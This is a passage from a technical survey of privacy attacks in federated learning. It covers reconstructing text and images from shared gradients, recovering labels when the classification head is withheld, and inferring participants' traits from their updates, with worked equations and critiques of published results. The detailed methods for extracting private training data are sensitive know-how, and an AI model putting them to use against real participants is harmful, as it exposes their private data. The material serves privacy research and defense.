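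Middle layers leaked more than the first one. Gradients from any one of layers 6 to 9 gave scores close to those from the whole model, and so did a few single attention matrices. In one example, the attack recovered "harriet alternated folk songs and pop songs together" exactly from the gradient of layer 9 alone, but got one word wrong when it used the whole gradient. The sentences averaged fewer than 25 words and the largest batch had four sentences, so these tests don't show what happens with long documents or large batches.

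In *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a gradient participants must hide to stop an attack. Their attacker knew the label and saw the gradient of one example at a time. Hiding the 20 percent of entries with the largest values protected two small image networks. To protect language models against LAMP, participants had to hide 40 percent of the gradient entries for BERT and 10 percent for GPT-2.

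Hiding whole blocks of layers was a much weaker defense. When the researchers hid all of GPT-2's attention layers, which hold 23 percent of the entries, the LAMP attack still scored 0.71 out of 1 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order. When they hid about a fifth of the layers at a time, scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and were highest with the layers nearest the output hidden. They tested only five sentences, so the differences between blocks are uncertain, but the attack recovered most of the words whichever block they hid. A classification head is also a block near the output, so hiding it alone may not prevent reconstruction.

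#### Why images and text gave different results

The image networks had much smaller layers than BERT. The first layer of the LeNet that Mo and colleagues used has 456 parameters, while a small colour photograph has 3,072 unknown numbers. The LeNet's fully connected layers are larger, but for a single record their gradients reveal only the layer's input, a condensed summary of the picture. One attention matrix in BERT has 589,824 parameters. Even if many entries in its gradient are redundant, they constrain a short sentence far more tightly than a LeNet layer's gradient constrains a photograph.

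Text, unlike pixels, also comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can correct a small error in a token's recovered embedding by replacing it with the embedding of the nearest token. A language model can then help recover the word order.

The attacks also differed. The single-layer failures in 2021 came from methods designed to match a complete gradient, so they don't prove that one layer contains too little information for reconstruction.

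#### Finding tokens without the head

Attention layers have a structure that lets an attacker avoid gradient matching, and with it the need for a head. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) describe it for the query matrix, one of the matrices that an attention layer applies to every token. If Z holds the tokens' vectors, one per row, and Q is the result of multiplying Z by the query matrix, the gradient is:

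gradient for the query matrix = Zᵀ · (gradient for Q)

Every column of this gradient is therefore a mixture of the token vectors. The head affects the proportions of each mixture, but not the vectors in it.

Suppose a sentence has two tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). In any weighted sum of them, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The gradient's columns, which might include (3, −1, 5) and (1, 1, 3), follow this rule. The attacker can work out the rule from the columns and test every token in the vocabulary against it. A token with the vector (1, 0, 0) fails, so it wasn't in the sentence. A different private head would produce different columns that follow the same rule.

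DAGER, an earlier attack, applies this kind of test to each token, but small numerical errors can make a true token fail. Kalikman and colleagues' attack instead starts with arbitrary vectors and gradually adjusts them until they fit the rules from several layers. On models that read the whole text at once, it recovered text with a ROUGE-1 score of 60 percent for batches of up to 16 sequences. On models that read from left to right, it did slightly better than DAGER on clean gradients. With added noise, it still scored above 70 percent at levels that reduced DAGER's score almost to zero.

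The server in these experiments observed only ordinary gradient updates. The procedure compares token vectors with gradients in the chosen layers and doesn't need the classification loss, so keeping the head private should not stop it. It is therefore the most serious reconstruction threat to transformer extractors that participants update in every round.

The method can fail on large batches. In a model with 768 numbers per token, 768 or more different token vectors can fill the whole space, and then every candidate passes the test. Recurrent layers have gradients with a similar structure, but in the domain-name study, an update covering 446,000 names would contain far more vectors than the test can handle.

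### Small modules on a frozen public model

Participants can also start from a large public model, freeze most of it, and send updates only for the small part they train. The frozen layers are public and contain nothing about the participants, but the attacker can still run inputs through them.

Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, compared what leaks when participants freeze different parts of an image network. They adapted two public networks to detect medical findings in chest X-rays, then attacked the first update from a participant with a single image.

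| Layers that the participant trained and shared | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 9.7 dB | 8.2 dB |
| All except the normalisation layers | 12.3 dB | 11.0 dB |
| Final layer only | 8.5 dB | 8.1 dB |

The attack produced a recognisable X-ray only when the normalisation layers were frozen, which agrees with the earlier finding that fixed normalisation makes reconstruction easier. After four rounds of training, the attack on ResNet50 with frozen normalisation improved to an average of 18.4 dB, although trained networks usually leak less. The results varied widely between attempts.

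Training only the final layer seemed to prevent reconstruction in Ziegler and colleagues' tests, but they tried only gradient matching. The layer's gradient still reveals a single image's feature vector, and an attacker with similar X-rays could train a generator to turn that vector into an image, as Beitollahi and colleagues did with photographs. Training only the final layer also reduced ResNet50's area under the curve for detecting a finding to 0.813, from 0.938 with only the normalisation layers frozen.

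#### Adapters and low-rank updates

An adapter is a small module that participants insert between the layers of a frozen model. Its first layer compresses each token's representation, for example from 768 numbers to 64, and its second layer expands it back to the original size. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead adds a trainable correction to an existing weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so a rank-8 correction to a 768 by 768 matrix has 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

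With fewer trainable parameters, an attacker has fewer equations, so more inputs fit them. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, found that searches from different starting points ended at different images whose gradients were nearly identical. Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and add numbers that mark each patch's position. When these numbers were frozen, the reconstructed patches often came out in the wrong order.

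Adapters also limit the exact leak, because each neuron can cleanly reveal at most one patch or token. The first fully connected layer in each block of a standard vision transformer has 3,072 neurons, while an adapter's compressed layer usually has 1 to 64.

LoRA weakens the test for tokens in a similar way. The gradient for A, the matrix that receives the tokens, still contains mixtures of their vectors, but it has only as many columns as the rank. With a rank of 8 and a sentence of 25 tokens, the eight columns cover only part of the space that the token vectors span, so true tokens usually fail the test. Badiya and colleagues note that DAGER requires the number of tokens not to exceed the rank. Software also commonly sets B, the other LoRA matrix, to zero at the start, so the gradient for A is zero in the first step.

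#### Recovery with a server that alters the model

Sami, Sen and colleagues, in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, showed that a malicious server can reconstruct training images even though each adapter has few neurons. Their server supplied both the frozen model and the adapters, and altered them so that image patches reached the adapters almost unchanged and different neurons captured different patches. The attack then combined the patches recovered exactly from many adapters.

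With 32 small CIFAR-100 images, each divided into four patches, the server recovered 110 of the 128 patches. With full-size ImageNet photographs, it recovered 90 percent of the patches from a batch of eight, 73.2 percent from a batch of 32 and 62.6 percent from a batch of 64. Reducing the adapter's middle layer to eight neurons only delayed recovery. In one example, the server recovered a single patch in the first round but the whole image after five rounds, because it could change the adapters each round to target other patches.

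These figures come from a server that replaced the public model with one built to leak, so they don't show what an honest server could reconstruct. Badiya and colleagues point out that such changes are easier to detect and may interfere with normal training. A frozen model that passes its input along unchanged would also be a poor starting point for classification, which participants might notice. Participants would be most exposed if they accepted a "pretrained" model from the server without checking it.

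#### Recovery from low-rank updates

Badiya and colleagues tried to recover images without altering any weights. Their server follows the training procedure but openly chooses the architecture, adding trainable position parameters to each transformer block. Their gradients help the server place the image patches correctly. The attack also uses an image generator trained on similar pictures to keep the search among realistic images.

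The tests used a small vision transformer with LoRA, mostly with a single image and a single training step. The baseline was an existing attack that used the same kind of generator. Adding the position gradients improved its PSNR by 10.1 dB on CIFAR-10, 7.8 dB on photographs of celebrities' faces and 11.7 dB on pictures of cars. A 10 dB gain cuts the typical pixel error to about a third. Since both versions used a generator, the improvement must come mainly from the extra gradients rather than from the generator's ability to produce plausible pictures.

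The server's choice of architecture is a mild form of interference, because participants who added LoRA to an ordinary public model would not send these position gradients. The attacker also knew the labels and matched the gradient of the classification layer along with the others. A participant that kept its classification layer private would withhold that layer's gradient and weights, so these results probably overstate what a server could recover from that participant.

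## Recovering labels when the classification head is withheld

Several of the reconstruction attacks assumed that the attacker already knew the labels. Labels can also be sensitive themselves, as they may be diagnoses in a hospital's data or a person's tastes in a photo-rating app. *Whispers of Data* (2025) notes that one participant's mix of classes can reveal the preferences of a person or an institution, and that the mixes of all participants together can expose the traits of a group.

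### Why the head's gradient reveals labels

The head computes a score z_i for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

For a record whose true class is c, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log Σ exp(z_j). A small increase in z_i raises the second term by p_i times the increase. It also lowers the first term by the full increase, but only if i is the true class. The gradient at the scores is therefore:

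gradient for z = p − y

The vector y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and the head's bias gradient is exactly p − y.

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so for a single record only the true class has a negative entry in the bias gradient. If the predicted probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the bias gradient is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), the record belongs to the second class.

For a batch of B records, the server receives the average of these vectors and can rearrange the formula to count the labels:

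class counts = B × (average probabilities − average gradient)

Suppose a batch has four records, the average probabilities are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and the average gradient is (−0.2, 0.05, 0.15). Subtracting the gradient from the probabilities gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and multiplying by four gives class counts of 2, 1 and 1. All three classes occur, but only one gradient entry is negative, so the signs alone would reveal only one of them.

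The participant doesn't send the average probabilities, but the server can estimate them by running similar data through the model. A rough estimate is enough for a small batch. If the server assumed a probability of one third for every class, it would get estimated counts of 2.13, 1.13 and 0.73, which round to the correct values. In a batch of 64, the same error in the probabilities would shift some counts by about two.

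The estimate is worse when a trained model processes unusual records. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested the reverse of extractor sharing, in which participants update only the head of a model that recognises ten kinds of sketch. They gave one participant five sketches from five classes, chosen because the model got them badly wrong. The five lowest entries in the bias gradient identified four of the classes. This method missed "line" because the model classified the participant's triangle, a single diagonal stroke, as a line with high confidence, which pushed the entry for "line" slightly above zero.

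A second rule, which also used the size of the weight gradients, found all five classes, but only when its tuning constant was between 0.00079 and 0.0188. When the server received only an average over five or ten participants, its estimated counts matched 75 percent of the labels, while assuming equal counts for every class would have matched 80 percent.

Two other attacks use the head's gradient, so they fail if participants never send it. *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that earlier methods assumed that no label occurred twice, needed non-negative activations or worked well only on untrained models, and proposes a method for updates produced by local training. *Fed-Listing* (2026) attacks graph neural networks, which learn from linked items such as people in a social network. The server simulates federated training on data similar to the participants'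 and collects the last layer's gradients from simulated participants whose class mixes it knows. It then trains a model to predict a class mix from such gradients.

### Working back from the layer below

Withholding the head's gradient doesn't remove the labels' influence on the layers below. Zhang, Chow and Li (2024), in *Building Gradient Bridges*, use this influence to recover labels when clients encrypt the last layer's gradient or keep it local. They posted their attack, GDBR, in December 2024 and have since revised the paper. The server needs the gradient of one lower layer, typically the one just below the last, and the head's weights. For a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, it takes these steps:

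1. It multiplies each of a neuron's weight gradients by the matching weight and adds the products. A weight gradient is the neuron's output gradient times an input, so the sum equals the output gradient times the neuron's output.
2. It divides this sum by the neuron's typical output, which it estimates by running 1,000 of its own images through the model. This gives the neuron's output gradient, averaged over the batch.
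3. It uses the head's weights W to work back to the scores. The gradient at the features is Wᵀ(p − y), so p − y = (WWᵀ)⁻¹W × (gradient at the features).
4. It estimates the average probabilities from the same images, applies the formula for class counts, and rounds the result to whole numbers that add up to the batch size.

If participants withhold several layers, the server repeats the third step for each one.

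For example, suppose a neuron has weights (0.1, 0.2) and receives the input (1, 2), so its output is 0.5. If its output gradient is −0.05, the participant sends weight gradients of −0.05 and −0.10. The server computes 0.1 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.025 and divides by the output, 0.5, to recover the output gradient of −0.05. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.20 and −0.15 for two other neurons.

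Suppose the head's weights for three classes are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The neuron with gradient −0.05 feeds classes 1 and 3, so −0.05 is the sum of the gradients at their scores. The sum is 0.20 for classes 2 and 3, and −0.15 for classes 1 and 2. The gradients at the scores always add up to zero, because the probabilities and the labels each add up to 1. The gradient for each class is therefore the negative of the sum for the other two, which gives −0.20 for class 1, 0.05 for class 2 and 0.15 for class 3. These are the values in the batch of four, so the server again gets counts of 2, 1 and 1.

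The recovered label counts depend on the head. If the weights for classes 1 and 2 were swapped in the participant's head, the same extractor gradient would give counts of 1, 2 and 1. A server that doesn't know the head can't tell from the gradient alone which counts are right.

The second step treats the features as roughly the same for every record. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a ResNet18 early in training and found that different images produced similar features and probabilities. The assumption should weaken as training continues, because a network classifies well by giving different classes different features.

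### How many labels GDBR recovered

Zhang and colleagues score an attack by dividing the number of recovered labels that match the true ones by the size of the union of the two lists. If a batch has 10 dogs and 6 cats and the attack reports 8 of each, 14 labels match and the union has 18, so the score is 78 percent although 14 of the 16 labels are right. A score of 81 percent means the attack got nearly 90 percent of the labels right.

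The table gives scores for batches of 64. The last column gives the score for guessing equal counts without looking at any update, assuming a random batch draws every class with the same probability.

| Network and dataset | Classes | GDBR, random batch | GDBR, batch with one class | Equal-count guess, random batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 74% |
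| AlexNet, house numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 85.6% | 81.7% | 74% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 84.1% | 89.6% | 74% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 89.8% | 94.3% | 31% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 95.2% | 98.8% | 3% |

With ten classes and mixed batches, GDBR was only slightly better than this guess. Its results for 100 and 1,000 classes are much stronger evidence of a leak, as are its results for single-class batches, where the guess would score about 5 percent. Single-class batches are also closest to the data of participants with unusual class mixes, who have the most reason to keep a private head.

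The server's estimates are almost as good with random noise as with realistic images. Using noise lowered the score from 95 to 92 percent on ImageNet and from 90 to 85 percent on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 81 to 83 percent on MNIST. Noise works because an untrained network reacts to most inputs in much the same way.

GDBR did worse on a small vision transformer. Across three ten-class datasets and batches of 16 to 128, it scored 53 to 70 percent with real images and 32 to 55 percent with noise. It was better at finding which classes occurred, scoring 79 to 94 percent with real images. The transformer's head had two layers, and the attack relies on the gradient of the lower one, which a participant wouldn't send if it kept both layers private.

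Taking several local steps weakened the attack, but more on some networks than on others. Zhang and colleagues tested one, two and four steps with batches of 32 and three learning rates.

| Network and dataset | One step | Four steps | Classes found after four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 81–83% | 62–66% | 97–99% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 69–73% | 10–26% | 65–85% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 57–61% | 28–65% | 83–98% |

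After four steps at the higher learning rates, the label counts recovered from AlexNet scored 10 percent on ten classes, which is worse than a blind guess. The list of classes present was still mostly right in many cases. Participants in federated averaging often take hundreds of steps, and these tests don't show how much label information would remain after that many.

### What GDBR needs

GDBR requires the server to know the head that the participant used and to see each participant's update separately, with no protocol hiding the individual updates in a sum. If the server received only the sum, it could at best estimate the class counts of the whole group.

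Zhang and colleagues also adjusted some networks. In a ResNet, they replaced the usual averaging of each feature map just before the head with a convolutional layer whose gradient the server could use. They say that this change doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but the attack as they describe it doesn't work on an ordinary ResNet. They also left out the head's biases and drew its starting weights from between 0.01 and 0.2, whereas heads normally start with both positive and negative weights. In a test on a six-layer network, the usual starting weights made the attack only slightly less accurate.

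Label recovery also depends on how much of the network a participant withholds. In the six-layer network, it worked better with gradients from layers closer to the output. In VGG11, accuracy dropped sharply when the server had only the gradient of the first fully connected layer, because that layer's inputs vary too much between images for the server to estimate them well.

Exposure to GDBR therefore varies among the schemes that share the extractor repeatedly. A FedPer participant is exposed if the server supplied its first head and the participant takes a single step in its first round. In FedBABU, the server always knows the fixed head, but the features and probabilities become harder to estimate as the extractor learns. FedRep doesn't meet GDBR's conditions even in the first round, because its participants train the head before the extractor.

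### An attack on FedRep

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Label Inference Attack in Federated Transfer Learning via Contrastive Meta Learning*, attacked FedRep without knowing the classification head. Their server follows the protocol. It uses images whose labels it knows to compare the extractor it sent to a participant with the one the participant returned, and doesn't try to compute p − y.

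The server had 500 labelled images, and 150 of them came from the target participant. The target had 3,000 images, so the attacker already held 5 percent of its data. The attack combines three kinds of information:

- The server runs each labelled image through the returned extractor and records the outputs of all seven layers. Small networks condense these outputs, and a "meta-classifier" learns to predict the label from them.
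- It runs the image through the extractor that it sent out and gives the meta-classifier the difference between the two outputs.
- It uses contrastive learning to train another network, which places the returned extractor's outputs for different images close together and keeps them away from the outputs of the extractor that it sent out. This is meant to isolate what the participant's own data changed.

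The experiment used CIFAR-10, AlexNet and 20 participants, half of whom trained in each of 30 rounds. Each participant's class proportions were drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls the skew. According to *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), each participant holds a single class as α approaches 0, and all participants have the same mix when α is very large.

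The table gives the attack's success rates for two participants in the sixth round.

| Attack | Participant 0, α = 0.1 | Participant 10, α = 0.1 | Participant 0, α = 0.5 | Participant 10, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack using only the change in outputs | 26.7% | 38.3% | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| Earlier attack that adds a substitute head | 37.5% | 40.2% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Meta-classifier on the returned extractor | 61.2% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
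| Meta-classifier with the differences | 61.9% | 77.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Full attack | 67.9% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |

The paper's headline results are 77.51 percent for the meta-classifier and 79.11 percent for the full attack, both with strongly skewed data (α = 0.1). The 77.51 percent figure appears only in the introduction, and the closest figure in the results is 77.26 percent, for the meta-classifier with the differences. The 79.11 percent figure is for participant 10, and the same attack scored 11 points lower on participant 0.

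#### Guessing the commonest class

When data are this skewed, an attacker can score well by assigning every record the participant's most common label. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) reports that with α = 0.1, the most common class makes up 65.7 percent of a CIFAR-10 participant's data on average. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) lists the class counts of ten participants at the same setting, and the most common class's share ranges from 44 to 96 percent and averages 67 percent.

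The full attack's 67.9 percent on participant 0 is about what this guess would score on average. Its 79.1 percent on participant 10 is above that average, but the guess would score more than 79.1 percent for three of the ten participants in that list. Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with the two earlier ones but not with this guess, so the scores at α = 0.1 are weak evidence that the extractor leaked anything.

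The attacker would also know which class to guess. If the most common class makes up 66 percent of the target's data, its share in a random sample of 150 records will typically be within about four percentage points of that. An attacker with such a sample can estimate the class mix well without the extractor.

The results at α = 0.5 are harder to explain this way. The data are less skewed, so the most common class makes up a smaller share, yet the full attack still scored about 77 percent on both participants. But the meta-classifier labels images that the attacker already has, and the class, such as a horse, is usually visible in the image. A classifier trained on public photographs could therefore label them too. To show a leak of private information, researchers would need labels that depend on the participant, such as ratings of photographs. They could also check whether the returned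 extractor gives better results than one that the target never trained.

The earlier attacks score surprisingly low. With 150 labelled records from the target, even a poor classifier should learn to predict the most common class, which would usually score above 40 percent at α = 0.1. Either these attacks trained badly or the test images were more balanced than the target's own data. If the test images were balanced, always predicting the most common class would score only 10 percent, and an ordinary image classifier would be the right comparison.

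The substitute head's weak result also matters for membership inference from an extractor alone. Zhao and colleagues think the substitute head failed because the participants' private heads had become very different from one another. But the meta-classifier did much better with the same extractor, so the extractor's outputs must have contained more label information than the substitute head could use.

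#### Does training the head and the extractor in turn leak labels?

Zhao and colleagues argue that FedRep's alternating training may itself leak label information. The head first adapts to the participant's labels, and the extractor then adapts to that head, so over the rounds the shared extractor comes to reflect the private head. They also argue that averaging strengthens what participants have in common while local training strengthens what is particular to each one, so the difference between the averaged and locally trained extractors is informative.

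The argument is plausible, but alternating training also removes the signal that GDBR uses. When a head with biases reaches its lowest loss on the participant's data, its bias gradient, which is the average of p − y, is zero. If half of the participant's records belong to one class, the fitted head gives that class an average probability of one half. The formula for class counts then returns only the average probabilities, which the server can't compute without the private head. FedRep stops training the head after a limited number of steps, so some of the signal may remain.

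Label information could still reach the server through the head's weights. The gradient at a record's features is Wᵀ(p − y), and W now depends on the participant's labels. The average of p − y may be zero, but the extractor's weight gradients multiply each record's feature gradient by its inputs, so they don't cancel. To read labels from these weight gradients, the server would have to separate the effects of the unknown W and the unknown inputs.

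Participants may strengthen this effect by training the head and the extractor on the same records. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) notes that the original FedRep does this, and its own version draws separate batches for each. A head that has already fitted a record produces a smaller p − y for it, so reuse could also reduce what that record contributes to the extractor's update. Which effect is larger is an open question.

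Zhao and colleagues attacked FedRep but not FedPer, where participants train the extractor and head together, so their experiments don't show whether the training order matters. Adding the difference between the sent and returned extractors improved the meta-classifier by 0.7 points on participant 0 and 3.3 points on participant 10 at α = 0.1, and had almost no effect at α = 0.5. Contrastive learning added another 2 to 6 points. Most of the attack's success came from the returned extractor alone. The difference between the two extractors shrinks as training converges, so the researchers trained the contrastive part on early rounds.

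### Labels behind a finished extractor

GDBR doesn't apply to one-time extractor sharing, because the recipient never sees a single-step gradient. If the recipient knows the starting weights, it could try to estimate the class mix from the total change in weights, as *WARP* did for complete language models. It could also train a meta-classifier on the finished extractor if it had labelled records from the owner.

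A complete trained model can reveal the class mix of its training data more simply. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) studied a scheme in which participants share only their models' outputs on public data. The researchers trained a model on an uneven mix of CIFAR-10 classes, ran 500 images of each class through it and averaged its class probabilities. The averages partly reflected that mix. A recipient with only the extractor has no class probabilities to average, so withholding the head blocks this method.

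The four organisations in the domain-name study each trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless names, so class counts were not secret under either scheme. Recovering the labels would not have revealed which harmless names an organisation's computers had looked up.

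## Inferring traits of a participant from its updates

The examples in a participant's data often share traits that the model isn't trained to predict, such as the gender of the person carrying the phone. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), a sceptical review, argues that inferring such traits is generally a minor risk because it reveals a property of a whole dataset rather than of any individual in it. The review makes an exception for federated learning when a participant's data come from one person or a few people.

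### How a classifier learns to read a trait

The attacker needs some records of its own, with and without the trait. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker takes the current shared model and computes the update that a batch of records with the trait would produce, then does the same for a batch without it.
2. It repeats this for many batches and labels each update.
3. It trains a classifier, often a random forest (many decision trees that vote), to tell the two kinds of update apart.
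4. It runs the classifier on the update that the real participant sent.

An attacker can infer a trait from updates even when it is unrelated to the task, because networks also learn features that the task doesn't need. Suppose a network for recognising smiles contains a feature that is 1 for people with glasses and 0 for everyone else. The gradient for a weight that reads this feature is the feature's value times the error passed down from the layer above, averaged over the batch. A batch of two photos with glasses and errors of 0.5 and −0.3 gives a gradient of 0.1, while a batch of two photos without glasses always gives 0.

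Melis, Song and colleagues demonstrated the attack on jointly trained networks in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018). When two parties trained a gender classifier on photos, the attack perfectly identified batches showing people in sunglasses, although sunglasses and gender were almost uncorrelated. With 12 participants, the attack's area under the curve (AUC) fell to about 0.8. Around the same time, Ganju and colleagues inferred properties of training data from the weights of finished, fully connected networks.

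### Why more data doesn't hide a shared trait

Later attackers needed few records of their own. In *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning*, Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) tested a passive attacker on census data, health records, speech and two sets of face photos. With 1,000 labelled records, the attacker achieved AUCs from 0.83 to 0.999. On the census data, 100 records were enough for an AUC of 0.92.

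Larger batches made the attack stronger, although they usually make gradient inversion harder. Every record in a batch had the same trait, so averaging kept its effect and cancelled other differences. The result was different in *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024), where the trait varied from record to record and the attacker's accuracy fell from 60 percent to chance as the local data grew from 64 to 256 records. Updates computed from thousands of a person's recordings may therefore hide what happened in any one of them while still revealing the person's gender.

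The attacker can also combine evidence from several rounds. If each of five rounds independently gives a 70 percent probability that a participant is a woman, and the attacker started with even odds, the combined probability is 98.6 percent. Real rounds are not fully independent, but Li and colleagues found that combining them worked better than any single round on most datasets.

Adding up the updates before the server sees them doesn't reliably stop it from inferring a participant's traits. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) exploits changes in who takes part in each round. Suppose three participants send the same number every round, and the server sees totals of 5 for A and B, 7 for B and C, and 6 for A and C. The server can work out that A sent 2, B sent 3 and C sent 4. Real updates change between rounds, so the server can only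 estimate what each participant sent.

Removing senders' names from updates may not prevent trait inference. *IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on a system in which participants add noise and an intermediary shuffles their updates. A participant with unusual data sends updates that point in similar directions from round to round, so the attacker can link them and infer coarse properties of the data.

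### A direct comparison on motion data

In *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers*, Jourdan, Boutet and Frindel compared full updates, extractor updates and full updates with added noise. They used two public sets of recordings from phones in people's front pockets, MotionSense with 24 people and MobiAct with 58. Each person was one participant, and the network learned to recognise six activities, such as walking, jogging and climbing stairs.

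The network had two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In the extractor-only scheme, FedPer, participants shared the convolutional layers and kept the upper layers private. The paper describes only two fully connected layers as private, so it is unclear whether the third was shared. In the noise scheme, participants added Gaussian noise to full updates.

To infer gender, the researchers had each participant train a model on 80 percent of their own data. The server then averaged only the women's models and sent the result to all participants, who trained it on their remaining data and returned it. A man's update should look different from a woman's, because the model he received was fitted to women. The researchers trained a random forest of 1,000 trees on 80 percent of the returned updates and used it to classify the rest. They repeated the test for a body mass index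 above 25, averaging the models of overweight participants instead.

In the test of participant membership, half of the participants trained a model, the server sent the averaged model to everyone, and all participants trained it further on data they had not yet used. The forest then had to predict from the resulting updates which participants had been in the first half.

| | Full updates | Extractor updates only | Full updates with noise |
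|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition, compared with full updates | – | 1% better on MotionSense, 7% better on MobiAct | 10% worse on MotionSense, 6% worse on MobiAct |
| Trait inference | About 90% accurate for gender on MotionSense | 10% to 20% lower, depending on dataset and trait | Up to 12% lower |
| Participant membership | Most accurate | Least accurate, close to 50% on MotionSense | In between |

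The paper's introduction gives the gain in activity recognition as 1 to 5 percent, not 1 to 7. Either way, keeping the upper layers private slightly improved the model and reduced what the attacker learned.

The protection was only partial, however. Gender inference on MotionSense was about 90 percent accurate, so a reduction of 10 to 20 percent would still leave it at roughly 70 to 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only the membership attack came close to chance, and the paper reports this only for MotionSense. Trait inference also became more accurate the longer participants trained locally, which Jourdan and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

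### How far the motion-data result carries

The samples were small. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for a test on 24 people and about 5 for a test on 58. The team repeated the cross-validation ten times, but that doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing so few people. The reductions appeared for both traits on both datasets, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

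The server in the trait test also broke the protocol by averaging one group's models. An honest-but-curious server couldn't do this, so the 90 percent figure doesn't measure what such a server would learn. The attacker also had the advantage of already knowing most participants' traits and training on their real updates.

The attack was weak in other ways. The forest learned from the partial updates that FedPer produces, but the attacker didn't imitate the private layers or combine evidence from several rounds. Li and colleagues show that a better-prepared attacker can do much better. When participants deleted the smallest 99 percent of their gradient entries, an attacker who had trained on complete gradients did no better than guessing, while one who had trained on equally reduced gradients had an advantage of 0.78. The advantage was 0.94 without any deletion. On this scale, 0 means guessing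 the most common answer and 1 means always being right.

Small changes to an update, designed to mislead the attacker, can fail in the same way. In *RecUP-FL* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2023), each participant chooses which traits to protect and alters its update so that a set of stand-in classifiers gets them wrong. The altered updates also misled types of classifier that weren't in the set. But when Li and colleagues tested a simpler defence of this kind against an attacker who had trained on altered updates, the attacker identified the trait every time, because the alterations themselves depended on the trait.

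Withholding layers also gives no formal guarantee. In the motion-data study, one attack did worse against one small network, and a better attack could reverse that result. The study also tried only one noise level, so it doesn't establish that private layers protect better than noise in general.

### Why private upper layers might hide traits better than inputs

An attacker can sometimes recover an input from the extractor's update without knowing the head, because the head's effect cancels. But trait inference depends on participants with the same trait sending similar updates, and private heads make those updates differ. In the example with glasses, a participant with another head might have errors of −0.8 and 0.2 on the same two photos, so the gradient entry would be −0.3 instead of 0.1. A classifier that had learned to detect values near 0.1 would miss this, while one that had learned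 to detect any nonzero value would catch it. The protection therefore depends on what the attacker's classifier has learned.

Private layers may also learn some of a person's individual traits. If they already fit the way someone walks, they pass smaller errors back to the shared layers, which then change less.

Leakage also varies by layer. When Mo and colleagues trained classifiers to infer traits from one layer's gradient at a time, leakage rose through the convolutional layers, peaked at the first fully connected layer and then fell. They suggest that this layer combines high-level features that make a trait easy to infer, while later layers keep mainly the information needed for the task. In the motion-data study, FedPer probably kept the first fully connected layer private.

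*Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning* (Feng, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can infer speakers' gender from updates to a network that recognises emotions. The attacker trained its classifier on updates from imitation models it had built from other public recordings. In one test, the first layer's update alone gave 93.7 percent accuracy, the same as all the layers together, so keeping the output layer private would not have protected the speakers. The second layer's update gave 59.5 percent and the output layer's 51.3 percent, barely better than guessing.

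The two findings are consistent, because the first layer in the speech network was fully connected and received ready-made speech features, most of them from pretrained networks. It therefore had the same position as the layer where Mo and colleagues found the peak. Private layers would protect traits best if they included the first layer that combines the extractor's features. Many image classifiers have only one fully connected layer, so withholding the head would be enough. In the speech network, the layer to protect was the first one, so participants would have had to keep the whole network private.

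There is also evidence that withholding the upper layers may not hide a participant's traits. Melis and colleagues examined a face classifier trained to predict gender and found that its lower layers grouped photos by race, while only the upper layers grouped them by gender. The shared layers therefore contained the trait. Mo and colleagues also point out that an attacker with more computing power may still be able to infer a trait that is hard to read from early layers.

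### Traits in a finished extractor

With one-time sharing, the recipient has no series of updates, but it can look for traits in the weights. It would train many extractors, some on data with a property and some on data without it, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define such attacks as distinguishing between possible training distributions. They note that the attacks are hard to separate from the purpose of machine learning, to capture statistical properties of data.

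Private starting weights make the attack harder. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so extractors with different starting weights can store the same feature in different neurons. Ganju and colleagues' attack therefore uses a representation that ignores neuron order.

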